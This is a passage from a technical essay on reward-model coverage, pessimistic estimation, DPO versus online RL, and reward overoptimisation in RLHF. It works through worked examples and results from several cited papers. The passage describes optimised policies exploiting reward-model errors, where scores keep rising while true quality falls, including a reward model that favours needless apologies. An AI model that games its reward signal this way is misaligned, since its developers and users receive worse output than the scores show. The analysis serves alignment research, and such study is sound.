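$$|\text{error in the gap}|\;\le\;\sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z}\;\cdot\;\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}$$

The first factor measures how unusual the new pair is relative to the training pairs, and the second is the average error on the training pairs. In the example, the first factor is about 1 for two responses that differ in a source and 10 for two that differ in a joke.

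If each response has its own separate weight, $\Sigma$ describes the earlier graph of comparisons. Even in a connected graph, a gap can be very uncertain if the only path between the two responses runs through a pair with few votes. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that estimates may become unstable when the graph is sparse or poorly connected.

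### One unlucky vote

A small gap in the data can lead to a poor choice of response, even if the rest of the data are plentiful. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four responses to one prompt. To make their example concrete, suppose the first feature is a false claim (true weight −1) and the second is a cited source (true weight 0.1).

| Response | False claim | Source | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
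| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

Of $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between responses 1 and 2, one is between responses 2 and 3, and none include response 4.

In that last comparison, the labeller prefers the response with the false claim with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. This comparison is the only evidence about false claims, so if that happens, the fit gives them a positive weight. Response 1 or 2 then gets the highest score, and choosing it loses at least 1 point compared with response 4. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 don't help, because they only refine the weight of a source. As $n$ grows, the expected loss approaches about 0.27. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every sample size, although one step of the written proof assumes more than 500 comparisons.

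Pessimism avoids the loss by ranking responses by a cautious lower estimate. Let $z$ now be the difference between a response's features and those of a baseline, here response 3. The lower estimate is

$$\text{lower estimate}=\hat\theta\cdot z\;-\;f\sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z}$$

where $f$ is the error bound from before. With 10,000 comparisons, the data determine the weight of a source to within about 0.04 (two standard errors), so the lower estimate for response 4 is typically about 0.06. A single vote can't rule out the true weight of −1 for a false claim, so the lower estimates for responses 1 and 2 are far below zero. Response 3 is the baseline and gets exactly zero, so the rule picks response 4. With only 100 comparisons, the margin for a source is about 0.4, and the rule will often settle for response 3, which costs just 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule's loss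 is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$.

Coverage here depends on how often labellers have judged the difference between two responses, much more than on how often either response appears in the data. Response 4 never appears, but it differs from response 3 exactly as response 1 differs from response 2, and labellers have judged that difference thousands of times. The gap between responses 2 and 3 is estimated from one vote, even though response 2 appears in every comparison.

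Without a baseline, the penalty would also apply to features that all responses to a prompt share, such as the prompt's topic. Comparisons don't determine the weights of these features, so the penalty could be arbitrarily large even for a response that labellers have compared thousands of times. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as a baseline.

Pessimism does not correct a wrong Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example, with 50,000 votes on A–B and 50,000 on A–C, the fitted gap between B and C is −1.79, with a standard error of 0.02. The standard error is so small that a pessimistic user would still confidently prefer C, although the true log odds are 2.20 in favour of B. Detecting the mistake would require votes on B–C.

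### How much coverage a policy needs

The loss of the pessimistic rule depends on a quantity called single-policy concentrability. In words, it measures how well the comparisons determine the gap between what a particular policy writes and a baseline. In the linear case,

$$\kappa(\pi)=\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\phi(x,\pi(x))-v\big]\Big\|$$

where $v$ is the baseline's feature vector and the average runs over prompts. Zhu and colleagues show that the pessimistic policy falls short of $\pi$ by at most a constant times $\kappa(\pi)$ times the error bound for the weights. This holds for any policy $\pi$, not just the best one, so the rule does almost as well as the best policy that the data cover. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, $\kappa$ is about 1 for a policy that writes response 4 and about 100 for one that writes response 1. The poor coverage of response 1 does no harm,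 because the rule avoids it.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the idea beyond linear scores. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of reward models under consideration, and let $g_r(y,y')$ and $g^*(y,y')$ be the gaps under model $r$ and under the true reward. The coefficient, with negative values counted as zero, is

$$C(\pi)=\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[g^*(y,y')-g_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(y_1,y_2)\sim\text{data}}\big[\big(g^*(y_1,y_2)-g_r(y_1,y_2)\big)^2\big]}}$$

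where $\mu$ is the baseline policy. The denominator is the typical error on the collected pairs. The numerator is how much the model underrates $\pi$ relative to the baseline. If the baseline is $\pi$ itself, the coefficient is zero, since nobody needs data to know that a policy is as good as itself. The paper points out that this is peculiar to preference data. Learning from numerical rewards has no such case.

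A cruder definition requires that $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stay below some constant for every response, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy that generated the training responses. By this definition, the data would not cover response 4. The definition is a safe choice when nothing is known about how a reward model generalises, but it does not account for features that responses share.

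Without pessimism, a method can fail even when the data cover the best response well, because any badly covered response can look better than it is. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove this in *Sail into the Headwind* for DPO and several related methods that fit a policy directly to comparisons. In their example, most of the data concern the best of three responses, but a single comparison involves a bad one. If the bad response wins that comparison, training moves the policy toward it. The policy's true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, then falls more than 0.15 short of the best available. The probability of this is at least 10% at every sample size.

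Most of these methods try to keep the policy near the reference, but the proof shows that this doesn't prevent the failure. Developers often reuse comparisons between other models' responses, so a policy can stay near the reference and still be far from the data.

Rashidinejad and Tian also describe the opposite failure. Suppose the initial policy already favours the best response, but the data include that response in only one comparison. If it loses that comparison by chance, training makes the policy worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. Ordinary pessimism doesn't address this, because it also marks down good responses that the data barely cover. It can guarantee a policy that matches the best one the data cover, but not that training will preserve a good initial policy outside that coverage.

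### Low average error and high loss

The regret from optimising a reward model, meaning the true reward lost compared with the best policy, depends on the model's errors on the responses that the policy ends up producing. Developers usually judge the model by its average error, which can be small even when the regret is large. Suppose the reference policy produces 10,000 responses equally often, and the reward model scores them all correctly except one, which it overrates by 10 points. The root-mean-square error is only 0.1, and a test set of 500 random responses has about a 95% chance of missing the mistake. If the overrated response's true reward is less than 10 points below the best response's, a policy that maximises the score produces the overrated response every time, and the regret can be almost 10 points.

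*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines a coverage coefficient $D$ that links the two kinds of error. $D^2$ is the largest possible ratio of two candidate reward models' squared disagreement about one response to their mean squared disagreement over the reference policy's responses. In the example it is 100/0.01, or 10,000, so an average error of 0.1 allows an error of 10 on a single response.

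If a reward model could score every response independently, $D^2$ would be the inverse of the rarest response's probability, which is extremely large for a language model. Shared features keep it much smaller. For a linear model with $d$ features, Zhao and colleagues note that a suitable reference policy brings $D^2$ down to roughly $d$. With 1,000 features, the worst error would then be about 32 times the average error, regardless of how many responses are possible. An ordinary reference policy may give a much larger $D^2$, because its responses weren't chosen to cover every direction in feature space.

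### Why DPO needs more coverage than reinforcement learning

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) examines two ways to use the same fixed set of comparisons. Offline methods such as DPO fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Online methods first train a reward model on them, then let the policy write new responses, which the reward model scores. "Online" refers only to these new responses, since neither method collects new votes here.

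They prove that DPO needs global coverage. For every policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

A policy can put all its probability on one response, so this requires the reference policy to give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, $C_{\text{glo}}$ would have to be at least $10^{470}$.

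An example with three responses shows why DPO needs such broad coverage. Suppose the reference policy generates only the first two, so labellers never see the third. DPO's loss depends on how much training has changed the probability of the first response relative to that of the second. Halving both probabilities lowers both scores by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change, but the third response can now take half the total probability. DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty, but DPO applies it only to responses in the data, so the penalty doesn't prevent this shift.

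In the formal version, the scores that DPO implies are accurate on the reference policy's responses, but the objective is still minus infinity. The third response's true reward is finite, but the reference policy gives that response a probability of exactly zero, which makes the KL penalty infinite. Real language models give every text some probability, so the actual damage is finite and depends on what the policy writes instead.

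Reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to the policy's own responses, so it penalises the leak as soon as the policy starts writing the third response. Song and colleagues assume that the learned scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The trained policy must achieve at least as high an objective as the reference policy, which pays no penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

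The data therefore only need to cover policies within this distance of the reference policy. This is called partial coverage, and its constant cannot exceed the global one. In both cases, the bound on the loss is proportional to the coverage constant times the reward model's root-mean-square error.

The result assumes that scores are bounded. If the reward model gave the third response an infinite score, no penalty could stop the policy from favouring it, and reinforcement learning would fail in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise scores. The score that DPO implies, by contrast, is the logarithm of a probability ratio, which has no natural limit.

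Bounded scores are not enough. Suppose the reference policy generates a response one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 2 points relative to the others. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the response's odds by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and generates it 99.8% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the factor is only about 7 and the response remains rare. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the probability ratio can grow exponentially with the allowed KL divergence, but they assume it stays reasonably small. They also conjecture that a KL penalty can't succeed when the data cover only the best policy. Explicit pessimism can succeed in that case, but they consider the known algorithm to require too much computation for language models.

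Their experiments added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the policy's own responses, and left the comparisons unchanged. The results are consistent with the theory. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, the KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49 with the penalty, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 51%. Full reinforcement learning still had a higher win rate. With a Llama 3 model on general chat, ordinary DPO lowered the average MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the version with the extra penalty scored 8.09. These results suggest that a policy's drift away from the data accounts for some of DPO's weakness, but how much is unclear because the extra penalty also reduces overfitting to the comparisons.

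### From linear scores to neural networks

The linear analysis treats the features as fixed and trains only the last layer. Developers normally train the whole network, which changes the features, so a direction that the comparisons never varied at the start may change during training. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear scores by replacing feature differences with the gradients of the score gaps. The new bound has an extra term that depends on how strongly the score function curves and doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons grows. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove this term.

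If the Bradley-Terry model is right and the network can represent the true reward, then the true reward minimises the loss on unlimited data, even for a nonlinear network. But other parameter settings may reach the same minimum. They give the same reward gaps between compared responses as the true reward, but can differ from it anywhere else.

The failures of linear reward models carry over to neural networks more easily than the guarantees do. A network with frozen features and a trainable last layer is a linear model, so one unlucky vote can cause the same error as in the four-response example. If all the layers are trained, the proof that pessimism works no longer applies, and the data still lacks the same votes. Zhu and colleagues say that their pessimistic rule may not be directly usable with neural networks, and present the usual KL penalty as one of several approximations to it. Rashidinejad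 and Tian's counterexamples show that this approximation can fail when the comparisons come from another model.

A more flexible network can also replace one kind of error with the other. Suppose labellers prefer a 200-word answer to a 100-word answer 73% of the time, and prefer it to a 300-word answer equally often. Scores of 0, 1 and 0 for the 100-, 200- and 300-word answers reproduce these votes, so the Bradley-Terry model is right. But a score that is linear in length can't rise and then fall. It gains a point per 100 words if the data only compare 100 with 200 words, loses a point per 100 words if they only compare 200 with 300, and stays flat if they contain both comparisons equally often. The result depends on the sampled pairs, as it did for A, B and C, but here because the score function is too simple.

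A neural network can learn the curve if it is trained on both pairs. If it is trained only on answers of up to 200 words, a score that keeps rising and one that starts to fall fit the votes equally well. Its score for a 1,000-word answer then depends on its pretraining, architecture and training details, and linear theory can't predict whether these will raise or lower it.

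## How scores hold up while a policy is optimised

Optimisation exposes a reward model's errors in two ways. Picking the highest-scoring response favours responses that the reward model overrates, even when every candidate is ordinary text from the reference policy. Training also moves the policy towards text that labellers never compared, where the errors may be larger. A reward model can have both problems even if it passes a calibration test on held-out comparisons.

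### Selection among familiar responses

Suppose the responses to a prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and each score equals quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, the scores rank 75% of random pairs correctly, which is about the accuracy of many real reward models. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises the score by an average of 2.5 points.

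Quality rises by only 1.25. A response with a very high score tends to be good and also to have a favourable error, and because quality and error vary equally here, each accounts for half of the excess. Scores without errors would have gained 1.77. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With the score $s$, quality $q$ and error $e$ all measured from their averages,

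$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}\;s$$

They call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Halving every score corrects the forecast, because the halved score equals the expected quality at every score level. Best-of-16 then gains 1.25 in both halved score and quality. Halving doesn't change which responses are picked, though, so it doesn't recover the half point of quality lost to scoring errors.

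The correction has to hold for the highest scores, where a test set has few examples. The winner of a best-of-16 is typically in the top 6% of scores, and the winner of a best-of-1,000 in the top 0.1%. ECE mostly measures calibration at lower scores, and it pools prompts, so it can miss miscalibration on one type of prompt. If the errors on proofs have a standard deviation of 2, best-of-16 raises the score on proofs by 3.9 but quality by only 0.8. Halving the scores would still predict a quality gain about two and a half times the actual one.

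With bell-shaped errors, more selection always raises quality, but by less than it raises the scores. A rare, large error can reverse the gain. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose one response in 1,000 is a needless apology with a quality of −1 and a score of 8, and the rest are as before.

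| Candidates | Score, ordinary errors only | Quality, ordinary errors only | Score, with rare apologies | Quality, with rare apologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.0 | −1.0 |

Somewhere above 100 candidates, overoptimisation begins, and the score keeps rising while quality falls. Selection alone can cause this, since every candidate comes from the unchanged reference policy. The scoring errors responsible are rare, so they can easily be absent from an ordinary test set or barely affect its results.

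### Why errors at the top of the scale dominate

Reinforcement learning doesn't pick one winner, but it favours high scores in a similar way. The optimal policy weights the reference policy's responses by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the average squared error on its own responses is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\,(r-r^*)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

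where $r$ is the learned score and $r^*$ the true reward. An ordinary test measures the same error without the exponential weights.

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of the reference policy's responses at 0, with errors of 0.1, and the remaining 1% at 3, with errors of 2. Its root-mean-square error is 0.22 on the reference policy's responses. On the optimal policy's responses, it is 0.43 with $\beta=2$, 0.83 with $\beta=1$ and 1.79 with $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.5$, the high-error responses make up 80% of the optimal policy's output, up from 1% of the reference policy's.

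Whether a reward model's error shows up in the policy's output also depends on the error's direction. Optimisation makes the policy produce overrated responses far more often and stop producing underrated ones, so people who read only that output won't discover that the reward model scored the underrated responses too low.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study how this weighting affects a network that has to learn its own features, a case the linear theory of coverage leaves out. They replace text with random vectors, and the true reward depends only on a vector's position along one hidden direction (a "single-index" model). A two-layer network must first find this direction from noisy rewards and then learn how reward varies along it.

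Both stages weight examples by the exponential of their reward divided by a temperature, which plays the role of $\beta$. Higuchi and colleagues prove that, in the first stage, a constant fraction of the network's neurons find the direction if the temperature is above a threshold that doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. They warn that a much lower temperature at this stage would concentrate training on a few misleading examples with high rewards. Once the network has found the direction, the temperature can come down.

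The learning error limits how far the temperature can be lowered. A lower temperature concentrates the final policy on better responses, but it also multiplies the harm from any mistake about them. The bounds support only a limited range of temperatures. That range shrinks if the training weights come from an earlier, imperfect reward model instead of the true rewards, and a developer would normally have only the imperfect model.

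These theorems concern random vectors and numerical rewards, so they don't give a usable value of $\beta$ for a chatbot. The exponential weighting doesn't depend on the theorems' assumptions, because it follows directly from the form of the optimal policy.

The weighting also explains how selecting for high scores shifts the distribution of responses. Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy's scores then follow the same curve, moved up by $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, half of its responses score above 2, compared with 2.3% of the reference policy's. With $\beta=0.25$, half score above 4, and a dataset of 30,000 pairs from the reference policy would contain about two such responses. The policy now mostly writes text that labellers have hardly seen, so calibration on the rest of the data is little evidence of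 calibration on that text.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Repeated human labelling would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for up to 90,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a policy against a small model and scored the results with the large one.

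The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. These curves fitted the gold reward, measured from its starting level:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or 1.8 for 16 candidates. If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the gold reward peaks with a gain of 1.25 at $d=2.5$, which takes about 1,400 candidates. Extrapolating the initial slope to that point would give a gain of 2.5. Halving $b$ doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

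Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. But their extrapolations of the small models' own scores to larger KL divergences were too low, so a developer could not have calculated the gap between score and gold reward in advance.

Before plotting, Gao and colleagues used temperature scaling to fit each small model's scores to the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs. The scores still diverged from the gold reward during optimisation, so miscalibration on the original text doesn't explain this gap.

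As they point out, selection with independent, bell-shaped errors doesn't explain the curves either, because the gold reward would then never fall. Either the errors had a different distribution, like the rare apologies above, or another effect lowered the gold reward. Best-of-N can't fully separate these explanations, because a response that beats 59,999 others probably resembles little in the training data.

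They also varied the components one at a time:

- Larger reward models reached higher gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, $a$ could stay the same for every size and only $b$ had to change, so size mattered mainly for how soon the gains faded.
- More comparisons helped, though the constants followed no clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training four times on the same data made no difference to the gold reward, whereas four times as much data helped substantially.
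- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between score and gold reward.
- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain in score, so the same KL divergence means different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.
- A KL penalty worked like stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was no better with the penalty than without it, and the small model's score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap.

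The result for the penalty fits poorly with the theory in which the penalty protects the policy from badly covered responses, though Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings. Limiting the distance still avoids the decline if the limit comes before the peak, however the developer imposes it.

### How many comparisons buy how much optimisation

The missing formula for data arrived in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a deliberately simple model. The quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

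$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The term with $K$ limits how far any policy can move toward good responses, even with perfect knowledge, and gives the rise with the square root of KL divergence that Gao and colleagues saw. The term with $M$ comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the prompt. In this model nothing is known about any other response, so the best a policy can do is write the best of the relevant ones. The highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. An explicit construction of a set of comparisons and a scoring rule comes within a constant factor of the limit, with or without noise in the labels.

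$\sqrt{\log M}$ grows very slowly with the number of comparisons $M$. If the gain were exactly proportional to it, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. They then used these models for best-of-$N$ sampling on 128 new prompts, with $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any $N$.

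For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which wasn't significantly worse, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest model slightly better. For the two larger models with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ was significantly better. The data clearly rule out gains proportional to the number of comparisons, but they don't determine the exact form. The close fit from 600 comparisons upwards also makes the threshold of 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found unlikely here, perhaps because today's pretrained models need fewer examples.

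The fit is stronger evidence for the formula than for the reasoning behind it. In the theory, comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset. But every response tested in the experiment was outside the dataset, so the reward models must have generalised through features that responses share, which the theory leaves out.

That also makes the advice on KL divergence hard to apply. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. For 300,000 comparisons, $\log(pM)$ is about 13 if $p$ is 1 and about 8 if $p$ is 1%, and nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. The advice still implies that a developer with little preference data should stop sooner, and that a hundred times more data justifies only a modestly longer run.

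The experiment measures the effect of selecting among responses from a fixed reference policy. The researchers trained no policy, so it leaves out most of the distribution shift that training would cause. Besides best-of-N, they tried an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but it only reweighted the same 8,192 responses. They also collected no human labels and, as in the 2022 work, treated the gold model's scores as true quality, including any bias in them. If the gold model and the smaller models both overrate long answers, the measured curves understate the drop in quality that people would see.

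The problem persists without a separate reward model. As Aouad and colleagues note, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall for methods that fit the policy directly to comparisons.

### Excessive spread and unfamiliar responses

Some errors at the top of the scale may come from the way training stretches the scores. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace this to the Bradley-Terry loss. With one verdict per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even after the model ranks the pair correctly. The score is the product of the last layer's weights $w$ and the hidden state $h$, the network's internal summary of the text:

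$$r(x,y)=\|w\|\cdot\|h(x,y)\|\cdot\cos\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between them. The size of $w$ stayed close to 1 throughout training, so the larger gaps had to come from $h$. The difference between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew steadily, and it grew much more for some pairs than for others. The size of the hidden states also differed between familiar and unfamiliar text. Hong and colleagues see this excessive spread as the main cause of the reward model's failures on new data.

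Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss for a batch of $B$ comparisons:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,\text{chosen}})+r(x_i,y_{i,\text{rejected}})\big]\right)^2$$

This formula penalises the average score in the batch, which is a strange way to limit spread because scores of 10 and −10 average to zero and incur no penalty. It restrains the overall level of the scores, which comparisons don't determine, and weakly restrains differences in level between prompts. The gradient printed in the paper is proportional to each response's own score, which would fit a penalty on the average squared score instead. The hidden states did vary less in size after training with the penalty, so it seems to work as Hong and colleagues intended, but their derivation doesn't explain why.

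One study tested reward models on four combinations of familiar and new prompts with responses from familiar and new language models. The training set had 51,200 examples with responses from 17 language models, and four other models generated the unfamiliar responses. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold preferences. On new prompts with responses from familiar models, an ordinary reward model's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.705 with the gold ranking, which means the two agreed on about 85% of pairs. When the responses also came from new models, the correlation fell to 0.587, or agreement on about 79% of pairs. This drop matters for optimisation because training gradually makes a policy's responses less like those the reward model was trained on.

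Models trained with the penalty agreed best with the gold preferences in all four tests. Three alternative losses give mixed support to the diagnosis. A loss that pushes scores further from zero was consistently less accurate than ordinary training, and a loss that stops rewarding gaps beyond a fixed size sometimes did better, as expected if spread is harmful. But a loss that divides out the size of the scores did worse in every test, so size evidently also carries useful information.

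The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each kind of reward model. The gold reward stopped improving halfway through training with the ordinary model, but rose until the end with the penalty. The fall seen in 2022 did not appear in either run, though it might have with longer training.

Results without a gold model are less clear. On RM-Bench, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy on hard pairs, whose responses differ only subtly, from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade because, according to the benchmark's developers, accuracy on hard pairs better predicts how well a trained policy does. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the penalty wrote responses 39% shorter than the one trained without it. Its length-adjusted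 win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other policy.

These measures all assess either how responses are ranked or how good the final policy is. The study doesn't compare gap sizes with preference rates, so we don't know whether the less extreme scores are better calibrated or just smaller.

### Calibration on the policy's own answers

Checking calibration during training requires labels for responses that didn't exist when training began. These labels are easy to get for mathematics problems with known answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used such problems to track a reward over 25,600 of the policy's own answers in each training run.

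Their reward comes from a language-model judge, not a reward model trained on preferences. The judge, which has about 26 billion parameters, reads a problem and an answer without seeing the solution, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and froze it. They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps with Dr. GRPO, so the size of the probabilities affected the updates.

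| Measured on the policy's answers during training | Calibrated judge | Ordinary judge built on the same base model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 7.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −4 to −6 points | −9 to −13 points |
| Chance that a correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |

The ordinary judge takes its probabilities from the base model's next-word predictions, using the same prompt and calibration data as the other judge. Both judges were too cautious, and the reward stayed below accuracy by a roughly constant amount over the 100 steps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the reward overstated true quality.

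Training with the calibrated judge raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the real answers and 72.8% for random rewards. Training with the ordinary judge reached 75.5%, but with only one run of each, the difference between the two judges is too small to be conclusive. Halving the calibration error therefore didn't clearly improve the policy. One reason is that in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong, which left little to learn from either judge.

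Calibration worsened when the problems changed. In another run, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong. The judge gave an average probability of 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and the ECE rose to 11 points. In the data used to fit the correction, 36% of the answers had been correct. The judge therefore underestimated accuracy on a training set where most answers were right and overestimated it on one where most were wrong. This would be expected if the correction depended on the success rate in the data used to fit it. Similar errors may cancel out in the pooled figure of 7.4 points.

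For preference scores, the experiment shows that a frozen correction can still work after some change in the policy, but not that Bradley-Terry gaps keep their meaning. The judge predicts correctness rather than people's choices, and an answer key has no bias towards length or flattery that a policy could learn to exploit. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained no policy with an ordinary reward model, and on RM-Bench's response pairs a Skywork reward model gave much better probabilities than their judge, with a Brier score of 0.079 compared with 0.160. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge. They tested one small policy on one subject, and 100 steps may be too few for it to learn to produce answers that the judge overrates.

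To run the equivalent test on a preference model, a tester would sample pairs of responses from the policy at several stages of training and ask people which response they prefer. With four stages, five score-gap bins per stage and 300 votes per bin, this would take 6,000 new votes. Sampling pairs at random would leave the bins for large gaps almost empty, so the tester would have to seek out pairs that include the policy's highest-scoring responses.

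## Repairing coverage: new comparisons, reweighting and caution

A developer whose policy has moved away from the training comparisons can collect new ones, give the old ones different weights, or limit how far the policy relies on uncertain scores. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, split the resulting loss in a way that shows what each repair can reach. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that is optimal for the learned scores $\hat r$, $\pi$ a better policy, and $J$ the average true reward $r^*$ minus the KL penalty. Then

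$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*-\hat r]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

The first average is how far the reward model underrates the better policy's responses, and the second is how far it overrates the trained policy's responses. A prompt offset raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels in their sum.

Comparisons between the trained policy's responses reduce the second error. They may not reduce the first, because the better policy may produce responses that the trained policy never produces. Cautious scores keep the average second error at or below zero but make the first larger.

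### Collecting comparisons as the policy changes

Xiong and colleagues describe a loop that starts from whatever comparisons the developer already has.

1. Fit the reward model to all comparisons collected so far.
2. Find the best policy for its scores, with a KL penalty that still refers to the original reference policy.
3. Choose a second policy to supply the other half of each pair.
4. For a batch of prompts, draw one response from each policy and ask labellers which is better.
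5. Add the votes to the data and repeat.

Anthropic and Meta have typically run such loops weekly, with crowdworkers talking to the newest model. For Llama 2, Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout.

Each round also makes the next one more informative. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove this for DPO with linear features and Bradley-Terry labellers. Let $d_k$ be the distance between the fitted weights and the right ones after $k$ rounds. Let $C(d)$ measure how badly the worst policy within distance $d$ covers the target policy. It is 1 at distance zero and at most $e^{2d}$. Their bound has the form

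$$d_{k+1}\le a\sqrt{C(d_k)}$$

where $a$ shrinks with the square root of the batch size. A smaller error now means better coverage in the next batch, which means a still smaller error. Suppose coverage is as bad as it can be, $a=0.1$ and the initial distance is 3.

| Batches collected | Error bound, each batch from the latest policy | Error bound, all batches from the first policy |
|---|---|---|
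| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

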